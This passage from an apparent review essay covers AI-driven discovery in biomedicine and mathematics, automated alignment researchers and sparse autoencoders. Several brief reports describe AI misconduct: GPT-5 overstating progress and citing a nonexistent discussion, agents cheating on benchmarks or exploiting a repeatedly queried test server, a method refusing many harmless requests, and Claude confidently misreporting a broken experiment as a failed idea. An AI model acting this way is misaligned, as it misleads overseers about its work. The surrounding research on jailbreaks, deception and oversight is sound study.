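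Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin as the first to propose this class of drug for the dry form of the disease because of its effect on how much retinal cells swallow. They traced the idea to a single paper Robin had read, which showed that Y-27632 helps sluggish human retinal cells swallow more. Other researchers had already suggested the class for the wet form, so the step was small, and some people called it obvious. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that if the idea seems obvious in retrospect, that suggests people find it believable. His reply supports the idea's plausibility but doesn't address the objection, which was to the claim that Robin had found something others would have missed.

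*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's May update (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), reports a further test in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Neither drug has been confirmed to slow sight loss in patients.

Kosmos, a successor from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, works mainly from data. A user gives it a dataset and a question, and in up to 12 hours it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) present seven discoveries made with academic partners. Three reproduced findings that Kosmos had not read, and the researchers consider the other four new. The seven are selected examples, and the paper does not report how many runs failed to produce a discovery.

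Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports, of which 79% were accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements about data analysis, 82% for statements about the literature, and 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, the category closest to literature-based discovery. The drug company Incyte agreed in 2026 to use Kosmos in its research, according to Particle News. This gives Edison a chance to test many more proposals.

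### Published answers to "open" problems

Machine-made results should be easier to check in mathematics than in the laboratory or the clinic, because checking a proof doesn't require a cell line or a patient. The first big claim was still wrong, because the proofs, though sound, weren't new.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had published, some of them decades earlier.

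Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the searches in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5 each problem listed as open and told it to search for an answer anyway. It found full solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results for ten more. They never caught it inventing a reference, but it sometimes overstated partial progress.

This was impressive as retrieval. One answer was in one of roughly 700 papers citing the problem's source. Another was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. A third solved a more general problem in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Older LBD programs miss links for the same reason, as CoPub Discovery did with dephostatin.

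In one case GPT-5 also supplied a missing step. An Erdős problem asks for a kind of network in which every group of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no connections among them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that nearly all *m* points can be split into two sets with no connections inside either, and supplied the observation that the larger set is big enough to give the result. This step is easy, but nobody seems to have published it.

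The same volume has a better example of a link between fields. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues had an unpublished theorem, from work in statistics, about covering a set with a small number of points. GPT-5 told them that their kind of cover was essentially the same as an "approximate Pareto set", which computer scientists use when several goals conflict. They compared the proofs and confirmed the connection, which at first could have passed for a hallucination. They then extended their theorem and removed a term from the classical bound in the convex case. Mathematicians could settle whether the connection was real by reading and proving.

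GPT-5 could also reproduce a published proof without citing it. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that never took place, it produced an elegant and correct proof. The two completed the solution themselves and then learned that Noga Alon had posted the whole result nearly three years before, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. Their check of GPT-5's proof had confirmed that it was correct but had not revealed its source. When they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh, it named Alon's paper.

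The label "open" has remained unreliable. *Quanta Magazine* (2026) reported that 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the GPT-5 searches, some of them because somebody rediscovered a proof from years earlier. As late as October 2026, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from open problems, dropped one because the answer was already in the literature.

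### From retrieval to new arguments

A model can move a mathematical problem from "open" to "solved" in three ways. It can retrieve an existing answer, recombine known results or techniques into an answer nobody has published, or produce a new argument that needs an idea found in no earlier paper. The boundary between the last two is blurred because almost every proof uses earlier ones.

Early counts mixed new solutions with ones already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and human experts examined 700 Erdős problems marked as open and found solutions to 13. Five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. So 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for solving open problems, especially as nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, about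 100 problems moved to "solved" after the searches began, mostly through literature search. In many cases models had combined known theorems, and at least two problems received an original proof.

During 2026, AI results in mathematics came to rely less on retrieving existing answers and more on recombination and new arguments. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. A week later, human mathematicians adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. This suggests that the model had done more than retrieve an existing answer.

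On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. They estimate that each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which is not unusual for new mathematics.

The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a kind of geometric space) with an object from ergodic theory, another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he recognises some of his own work and writes that the trick and two papers that used it appear in the solutions to two of the problems, which he considers as far apart as problems can be. This is the kind of long-distance recombination that Swanson hoped for, and it would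 be hard to call it only incremental, as Kostoff did the fish-oil link.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, with a condensed summary of the model's attempts at each. For the rest, specialists have to work out from the finished proof which ideas are borrowed. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks the papers contain plenty of "clever new ideas", and he expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with those ideas if they come to understand them all.

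*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest count, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. They include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Retrieval can explain very little of this, because problems that specialists discuss constantly are unlikely to have forgotten solutions. However, the count doesn't separate proofs that recombine known results from proofs that use new arguments, and nobody has done so systematically.

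### Why had models connected so little?

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, although they had memorised so much of what people know. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure, which is the kind of inference the ABC model describes.

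In the essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern Branwen proposed a way for language models to imitate the background thinking in which people sometimes connect two unrelated memories. A language model does nothing between questions and does not learn from its answers. In Gwern's proposed loop, a model would repeatedly draw two concepts at random and look for a connection, and a second model would critique the result. Good ideas would go back into the pool of concepts. Nearly all pairs would be worthless, so most of the computing would be wasted, but Gwern thought original ideas might require this waste.

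The proposal depends on how reliably the critic rejects bad pairs. If one random pair in 10,000 is worth pursuing and the loop tries 100,000 pairs, it will come across about ten good ones. A critic that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad pairs will pass about 1,000 of them along with those ten. The language models tested as judges of medical hypotheses accepted at least half of the false ones.

The results of 2026 have made Patel's premise out of date, at least in mathematics. They are also evidence that daydreaming isn't necessary. OpenAI's model applied Sauer's trick to two distant subjects while working on problems that people had chosen and stated, using about three hours of ordinary computing for each. Perhaps earlier models mostly lacked the skill to turn a connection into a proof, or perhaps few people had asked them to try. Gwern could answer that solving a stated problem is different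 from noticing a connection nobody asked about. No case in this section shows a model noticing such a connection without direction, since even Robin started from the name of a disease.

Choosing what to ask may therefore be the part of research that still depends most on people. Tao (2026) wrote in September that the scarce resource in mathematics is now identifying promising problems. He also complained that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results, which makes it hard to tell what the models cannot do.

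### What cheap and reliable checking changes

The success rate was higher in the laboratory than in mathematics, where results are easier to check. In the laboratory tests of CoPub Discovery and Co-Scientist, eight of the 13 single drugs or targets worked (62%), while OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of its 4,000 problems. These rates are hard to compare, because experts had selected the 13 from longer lists and the required effect was often modest, whereas OpenAI counted every problem it posed, including many that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In an earlier OpenAI announcement, the rate was 45% on a different set of problems.

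A low success rate is tolerable when results are easy to check. OpenAI published 372 results even though its model failed on more than 3,600 problems. No laboratory could run 4,000 drug experiments as easily, so biologists rely on the fallible judgement of experts or language models to choose what to test.

The quickest checks in mathematics take hours. When the model Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on a Sunday in July 2026, other people had verified it by the next morning, Fortune (2026) reported. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating that the formula is of the right kind and sends two different points to the same place. For longer proofs, mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Leech and colleagues report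 that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs. Someone must still check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem.

Ease of checking only partly explains AI's results in mathematics. Counterexamples are often the quickest results to verify, so they should dominate if ease of checking were the only factor. But djbinder found that they make up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Mathematics also has precisely stated problems, and nearly everything a proof needs is in the written record, whereas a biologist's hypothesis can follow from the literature and still fail because of something no paper mentions. Developers can also train models on proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong, so reliable checking may help most during training.

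In biomedicine, laboratory tests are cheaper and faster than clinical trials but less reliable. Testing a drug on cells in a dish takes days, but binimetinib did well in such tests after it had already done poorly in patients. Baricitinib's benefit is much more certain because thousands of patients took part in trials, but few hypotheses are ever tested that thoroughly. Asking several models to vote is no substitute for these tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of that year often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest of 1,125 research questions, probably because they had learned from similar data. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if they still make the same ones as each other, their agreement will add little evidence that a hypothesis is true.

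## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Progress on some alignment problems is also quick to check, because a researcher can train a small model with a new method and score it on a benchmark within a few hours. In two 2026 experiments, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave such problems to automated alignment researchers (AARs). The agents scored far above the human baselines in both. They built their methods from published techniques, nearly all from machine learning and statistics. Their lead over people seems to come mostly from testing many more versions.

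### Weak-to-strong supervision

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always being able to tell whether an answer is right. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, some of them incorrectly. A stronger model, the student, learns from these labels, and the researcher looks for a training method that makes the student better than the weak model.

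The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

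Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 without telling them what steps to follow. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. The main task for these two models was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each copy of Claude could train models, send predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and exchange findings and code with the other copies.

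Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. In the example above, these PGRs would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The 0.23 is therefore the result of a week's work on four published methods, and people with the same freedom as the agents might have done better. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test data more like practice data, so the 0.97 did not come from a strict held-out test.

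### Known parts in new combinations

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. All five consist mainly of familiar techniques.

| Method | PGR | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Finding a direction in the student's internal activity that separates true from false; making small random changes to the student and moving towards those that make its answers more consistent |
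| Expectation–maximisation | 0.78 | A statistical model of the teacher's mistakes; Bayes' rule; repeated re-estimation |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour checks to choose which of the teacher's labels to use |
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Training first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Measuring how much the student learns from each example; softening the labels of examples that teach it little |

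The second method uses a procedure that statisticians have relied on since the 1970s to estimate two unknowns that depend on each other. Here the unknowns are the correct labels and the teacher's error rates. Knowing the labels would reveal the error rates, and knowing the error rates would help to correct the labels. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, with several wordings and in both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
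2. Fit a model of the teacher's mistakes, in which the error rate depends on the teacher's confidence, the strength and steadiness of the student's leaning, and whether the two agree.
3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the student's leaning with the teacher's label, which gives a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and the labels, and repeat.

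For example, suppose the student's leaning implies a 60% chance that reply A is better, and the teacher picks A. On examples like this one, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better rises to (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 72%. If the teacher picked A half the time in either case, its label would carry no information and the probability would stay at 60%.

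Each of these parts already existed, so the agent's contribution was to combine them and find settings that worked. It is unclear whether the combination is new, because Wen and colleagues don't report searching for earlier papers that used it. Overlap density is built from textbook statistics, though they call it "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it.

### Results on other data and on a production model

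Data that the agents never used provides a better test of the methods. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to checking solutions in mathematics and computer code, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the figures. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

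The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the expectation–maximisation method, which had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production.

The trial seems to have failed at the first of the four steps. On the production data, the model leaned only slightly towards one reply or the other, which left too little information to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues had asked the model for a one-letter answer and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped. One failed attempt with a crude version of one step doesn't refute the method, but its value for large models is unconfirmed. The failure does show that a combination of known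 parts can stop working when one part behaves differently in a new setting.

### Where the agents got their ideas

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine received no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar approaches. Its final PGR was almost three times the human baseline, which is below 0.7.

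During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Agents given these ideas did much worse than agents that came up with ideas as they worked. Many of the ideas resembled one another, and many sounded well-founded but failed. Agents working from the pool also had to stick to the plan after a bad early result, when they would otherwise have changed course. These were preliminary runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. The results are consistent with the trial by Si and colleagues, in which experts' ratings of untried ideas poorly predicted how the ideas turned out.

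The same development runs included a comparison that bears directly on literature-based discovery. The agents had to learn from one another's findings, and the researchers tried three ways of sharing them:

- a database that agents searched by keyword
- a remote search tool meant to look more deeply
- a full copy of all the findings in each agent's own workspace

The full copies worked best because agents could browse them and come across useful results by accident. With the remote tool, agents still wrote queries that were little more than keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. The literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome stayed unconnected for a similar reason, since someone reading about one would search for the other only if they already suspected a connection. But the agents were browsing their own recent results on a single problem. PubMed is too large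 to browse in the same way, and even a language model would need some way to choose what to open.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AARs on a wider range of problems in August. The ten failures it covered included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, four "librarian" agents wrote a literature survey. Then five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

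In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the scores. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

The score resembles PGR. Chen and colleagues defined headroom as the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculated how much of it the method closed on each benchmark. They combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one result is zero. A method that closed half the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero.

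Requiring progress on every benchmark was justified, because agents could otherwise do well on one benchmark without solving the underlying problem. When a team of agents worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two related benchmarks the team had not seen.

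The methods from the full runs generalized better. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had withheld from the agents. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most of the tests with Petri, a tool in which one language model generates difficult conversations and another scores the replies. These checks are much stronger than those in the April study.

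Scores for following instructions, however, fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their samples were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' highest-scoring submission scored more than twice as high as the best accepted one, but it failed the checks because it refused too many harmless requests.

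Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a production model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model's alignment score on Petri reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is more encouraging than the April trial, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the large model instead of transferring a method from a small one. But the agent was also optimising the Opus model's Petri score, so the 65% is not the result of an independent test.

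Chen and colleagues studied only failures that a benchmark or an automatic audit can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judges may miss an agent's errors. Even on the measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating, though none of these became the reported method for any failure.

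### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The best AAR method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

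The people could not test their proposals and revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Someone who had run such a method once would have seen the problem and might well have fixed it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores usually overstates that method's true performance. At a steady pace over 48 hours, a team of agents would have scored about 20 methods in its first 6.4 hours, while the people submitted about four untested proposals per failure. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest.

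Their next experiment gives better evidence about the quality of the human ideas. They started 30 new runs, each from one human proposal, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents with a human proposal had to carry it out faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also suggests that the human proposals were reasonable starting points whose main weakness was a lack of testing, although this is less certain because the agents could abandon them.

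Giving each of a team's five members a different human idea did not help either. In seven runs on jailbreaks, these teams began with more varied methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting suggestions made a large difference. The April comparison involved only one team of each kind, so its result could be luck. Suggestions may also matter more for weak-to-strong supervision, where there may be less agreement on the best approach.

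People may still matter more in choosing the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that humans are still pivotal in coming up with ideas. Cotton-Barratt would class coming up with ideas as conceptual research. This finding is compatible with the August study's, because the agents in that study started with their benchmarks already chosen.

### What the literature contributed

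Chen and colleagues tested directly whether reading helps an AAR. They repeated the search for sycophancy methods with parts of the system removed and compared the best scores from each run's first 150 methods.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Literature survey, internet and one another's results | 23.3% |
| Survey and one another's results, no internet | 29.4% |
| One another's results only | 20.7% |
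| Survey and internet, but not one another's results | 17.1% |

Without internet access, agents scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. Agents with both the survey and internet access scored 23.3%, and there is no obvious reason why internet access should lower the score by six points. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than the gaps in the table, so the survey's benefit could be large or close to nothing.

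Even without the survey, the agents could use the literature from memory, because Claude Opus 4.8 had learned a great deal of published research in training. The experiment therefore measures what fresh reading adds to what the model already knows. The literature as a whole must contribute much more, since an agent that had never encountered machine-learning research could hardly have begun.

For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this clustering to the dominant literature on each failure. On two failures, the agents did switch to a different approach when it performed better. Still, agents that mostly refine the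 leading published method will rarely connect findings that nobody has connected before.

Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell, so the clustering did not obviously hurt performance. To see whether more original methods would do better, Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an agent could test a method only if a language model with web search judged it surprising enough. On a scale from 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best human ideas had novelty scores of 36 and 41. Scores from 21 to 40 are for close variants and obvious combinations of known methods, so the human ideas and the winners from searches without the novelty requirement were fairly conventional.

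The more novel methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Each failure had only one run, so these results show that a novel method can work but not how often. Part of the rise in novelty also comes from how the methods were selected, because the model that admitted them was one of the three that later rated them.

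Other research agents have the same weakness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on long AI research tasks and found that they could identify practical approaches and sometimes reach competitive solutions, but rarely produced anything genuinely innovative.

### An algorithm from 2010

A smaller experiment from March 2026 comes closer to what Swanson had in mind. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an attempt to improve sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to interpret. The researcher had built an artificial test with about 16,000 known features and could therefore check which ones an autoencoder had found. Claude Opus 4.6 ran overnight, proposing changes and testing them.

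By morning it had raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it raised the score to 0.97, matching a simpler kind of detector that had been trained with the right answers.

One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, an older technique for representing data with a few elements from a large dictionary. An ordinary sparse autoencoder chooses its features in a single step, whereas the paper's method, LISTA, checks what those features fail to explain and corrects the choice. The researcher had never heard of LISTA, but Claude found the paper online and added one such correction to the autoencoder, which improved the result by a few percentage points.

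In this case, an agent found a neglected method in a neighbouring literature and used it without anyone suggesting it. However, the researcher thought the idea would be obvious to someone who knew both subjects, and a commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers had discussed these older algorithms in 2024 and had used a related one. These objections resemble Kostoff's criticism of the fish-oil discovery, that the step was short and some specialists were already close to it.

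Whether the change helps with real language models is also unconfirmed. The version that worked best on the artificial test seemed to break on them, and a gentler version gave results too noisy to interpret. A proper comparison of one design change can cost over $1,000 in computing. The same commenter also warned that an agent trying enough ideas against one score will find some that win by chance, and the researcher agreed that this had probably happened here.

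An agent's negative results can also be wrong. In one case, a programming error meant that an experiment tested nothing, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the error only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

### Benchmarks for alignment research agents

Claude's kind of mistake seems to be common. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the one feature, out of 131,072, that best represented a concept such as Portuguese text. The agents could design their own tests but had no internet access. The best agent scored 65.8 out of 100, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (a top score of 92.9 against 98.9), but were much worse at finding features that make the model write about the concept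 (31.5 against 57.8). Tan and colleagues report that agents often misread their own measurements, which would limit how much they gain from running more experiments.

This benchmark covers only one kind of interpretability work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a short post from November, proposes a large benchmark for AI safety research in general. AISafetyResearchBench does not exist yet. It would collect tasks with numerical scores, such as making models resistant to jailbreaks, and use them to show which models can do which kinds of research. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving. None of the suggested tasks would test whether an agent can find something useful in another discipline.

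### Recombination or repeated experiment?

The agents needed both published techniques and a great many tests. Chen and colleagues also ran searches on sycophancy in which agents could use only certain kinds of training, which gives some idea of how much the techniques contributed.

| Training allowed | Best score in the full run |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
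| Imitating example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training a model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to possible answers. Allowing this one technique raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%. The winning method in the unrestricted search combined self-distillation with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The agent steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to match it. Both techniques were already in the literature, so the agent was recombining existing work.

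The agents in the first row of the table tried more methods than those in any other run but still finished last, so more experiments did not make up for the missing technique. Each row is again a single run, and the last increase, from 18.7% to 26.4%, is small enough to be chance. The gap between the top and bottom rows is harder to attribute to chance.

The work on deception shows that testing can add to a method even when the basic idea is the same. The best human proposal and the best AAR method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The AAR's version closed 82% of the headroom according to the paper, or 85% according to Anthropic's summary, which gives 20% for the human researchers. The AAR added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn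 to contradict everything it read. The human proposal had different refinements, and its author described the training settings as starting values to be tuned, but nobody tuned them for the baseline.

Much of the difference between 20% and 82% is therefore probably due to testing and revision. Some of it comes from the agent's extra refinement and choosing the best of many scores, and the study does not separate the three. Together with the runs that started from human ideas, this suggests that repeated experiments explain most of the agents' lead over people. Published techniques provided ideas worth testing, but the people had access to those too.

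Further testing may stop helping fairly early. Averaged over the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. A method near the middle did about as well as the winner, although eight methods are too few to show where the gains stop. Keeping records between projects could make testing more efficient. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that agents with such records found better solutions sooner across nine kinds of machine-learning task, but only one of the five agents kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons.

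Neither AAR study shows how well an agent can draw on distant disciplines. The librarians in the August study looked for safety training methods, research on the particular failure, explanations of its causes, and recent adjacent work. Nobody asked them to search for psychology research on human deception or economics research on incentive design. The agents' preference for the leading machine-learning method may partly reflect where the search began, and a wider search might have given them different ideas to test.

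## Ideas that alignment research took from other disciplines

People have already connected alignment to distant fields, which nobody asked the AARs to do. Three well-known examples are sparse coding, from neuroscience and signal processing; interactive proofs, from complexity theory; and safety cases, from engineering. Alignment researchers have spent years working on each, though it remains uncertain how well any of them serves its intended purpose in alignment. Like Swanson's famous cases, these examples illustrate what a link between fields can look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often such links succeed.

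### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

In the 1990s neuroscientists used sparse coding to explain how the visual cortex might represent an image with only a few cells active at a time. Signal-processing researchers worked on a closely related problem called dictionary learning. They looked for a set of building blocks, the dictionary, that let them assemble each signal in a collection from only a few blocks.

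Interpretability researchers had a problem that looked similar. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If that is right, finding the features is a dictionary-learning problem. The activity of a layer, **x**, is approximately

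**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

where each **d** is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. With more features than neurons, the equation has many solutions, and sparsity is what decides between them. Take two neurons and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activity is (0.6, 0.8), the first two features could both be active, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, or the third could be active alone at strength 1. A sparse method chooses the third. That is the right answer only if the network really uses its features sparsely.

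Bricken and colleagues kept the equation but solved it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few active features. They chose it after trying several classic methods, and it could handle 8 billion training examples. They also worried that the classic methods were too strong and might recover features that the language model itself could not access. This concern doesn't arise in medical imaging, where it doesn't matter whether the scanner could have reconstructed the image itself.

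Other researchers had explored this connection before 2023. Some had applied sparse coding to word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and Sharkey and colleagues had tried a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. Knowing both fields also helped. Trenton Bricken's Harvard doctorate was in systems biology, and the thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as something brains and AI have in common.

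Measuring success was harder than in signal processing. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory simple metric for whether the autoencoder was working. They relied partly on whether people could interpret the features, and partly on whether the same features appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

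### The negative results and the return to neurons

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's raw activity, was almost perfect. A classifier limited to one autoencoder feature failed even on the training data, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but distinctly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

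The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have done worse in this test, because a classifier that depends on a few understandable concepts won't necessarily generalise better. That is a good objection to this one test, but DeepMind's researchers were also reacting to failures on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. They recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative.

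*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had either the feature directions or the pattern of activity fixed at random.

| Measure | Partly random version | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained features could still be meaningful, but these measures are poor evidence for it. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. (The autoencoder that Claude improved in March 2026 did far better on its artificial data before any changes, so such results depend heavily on how the researchers build the data.)

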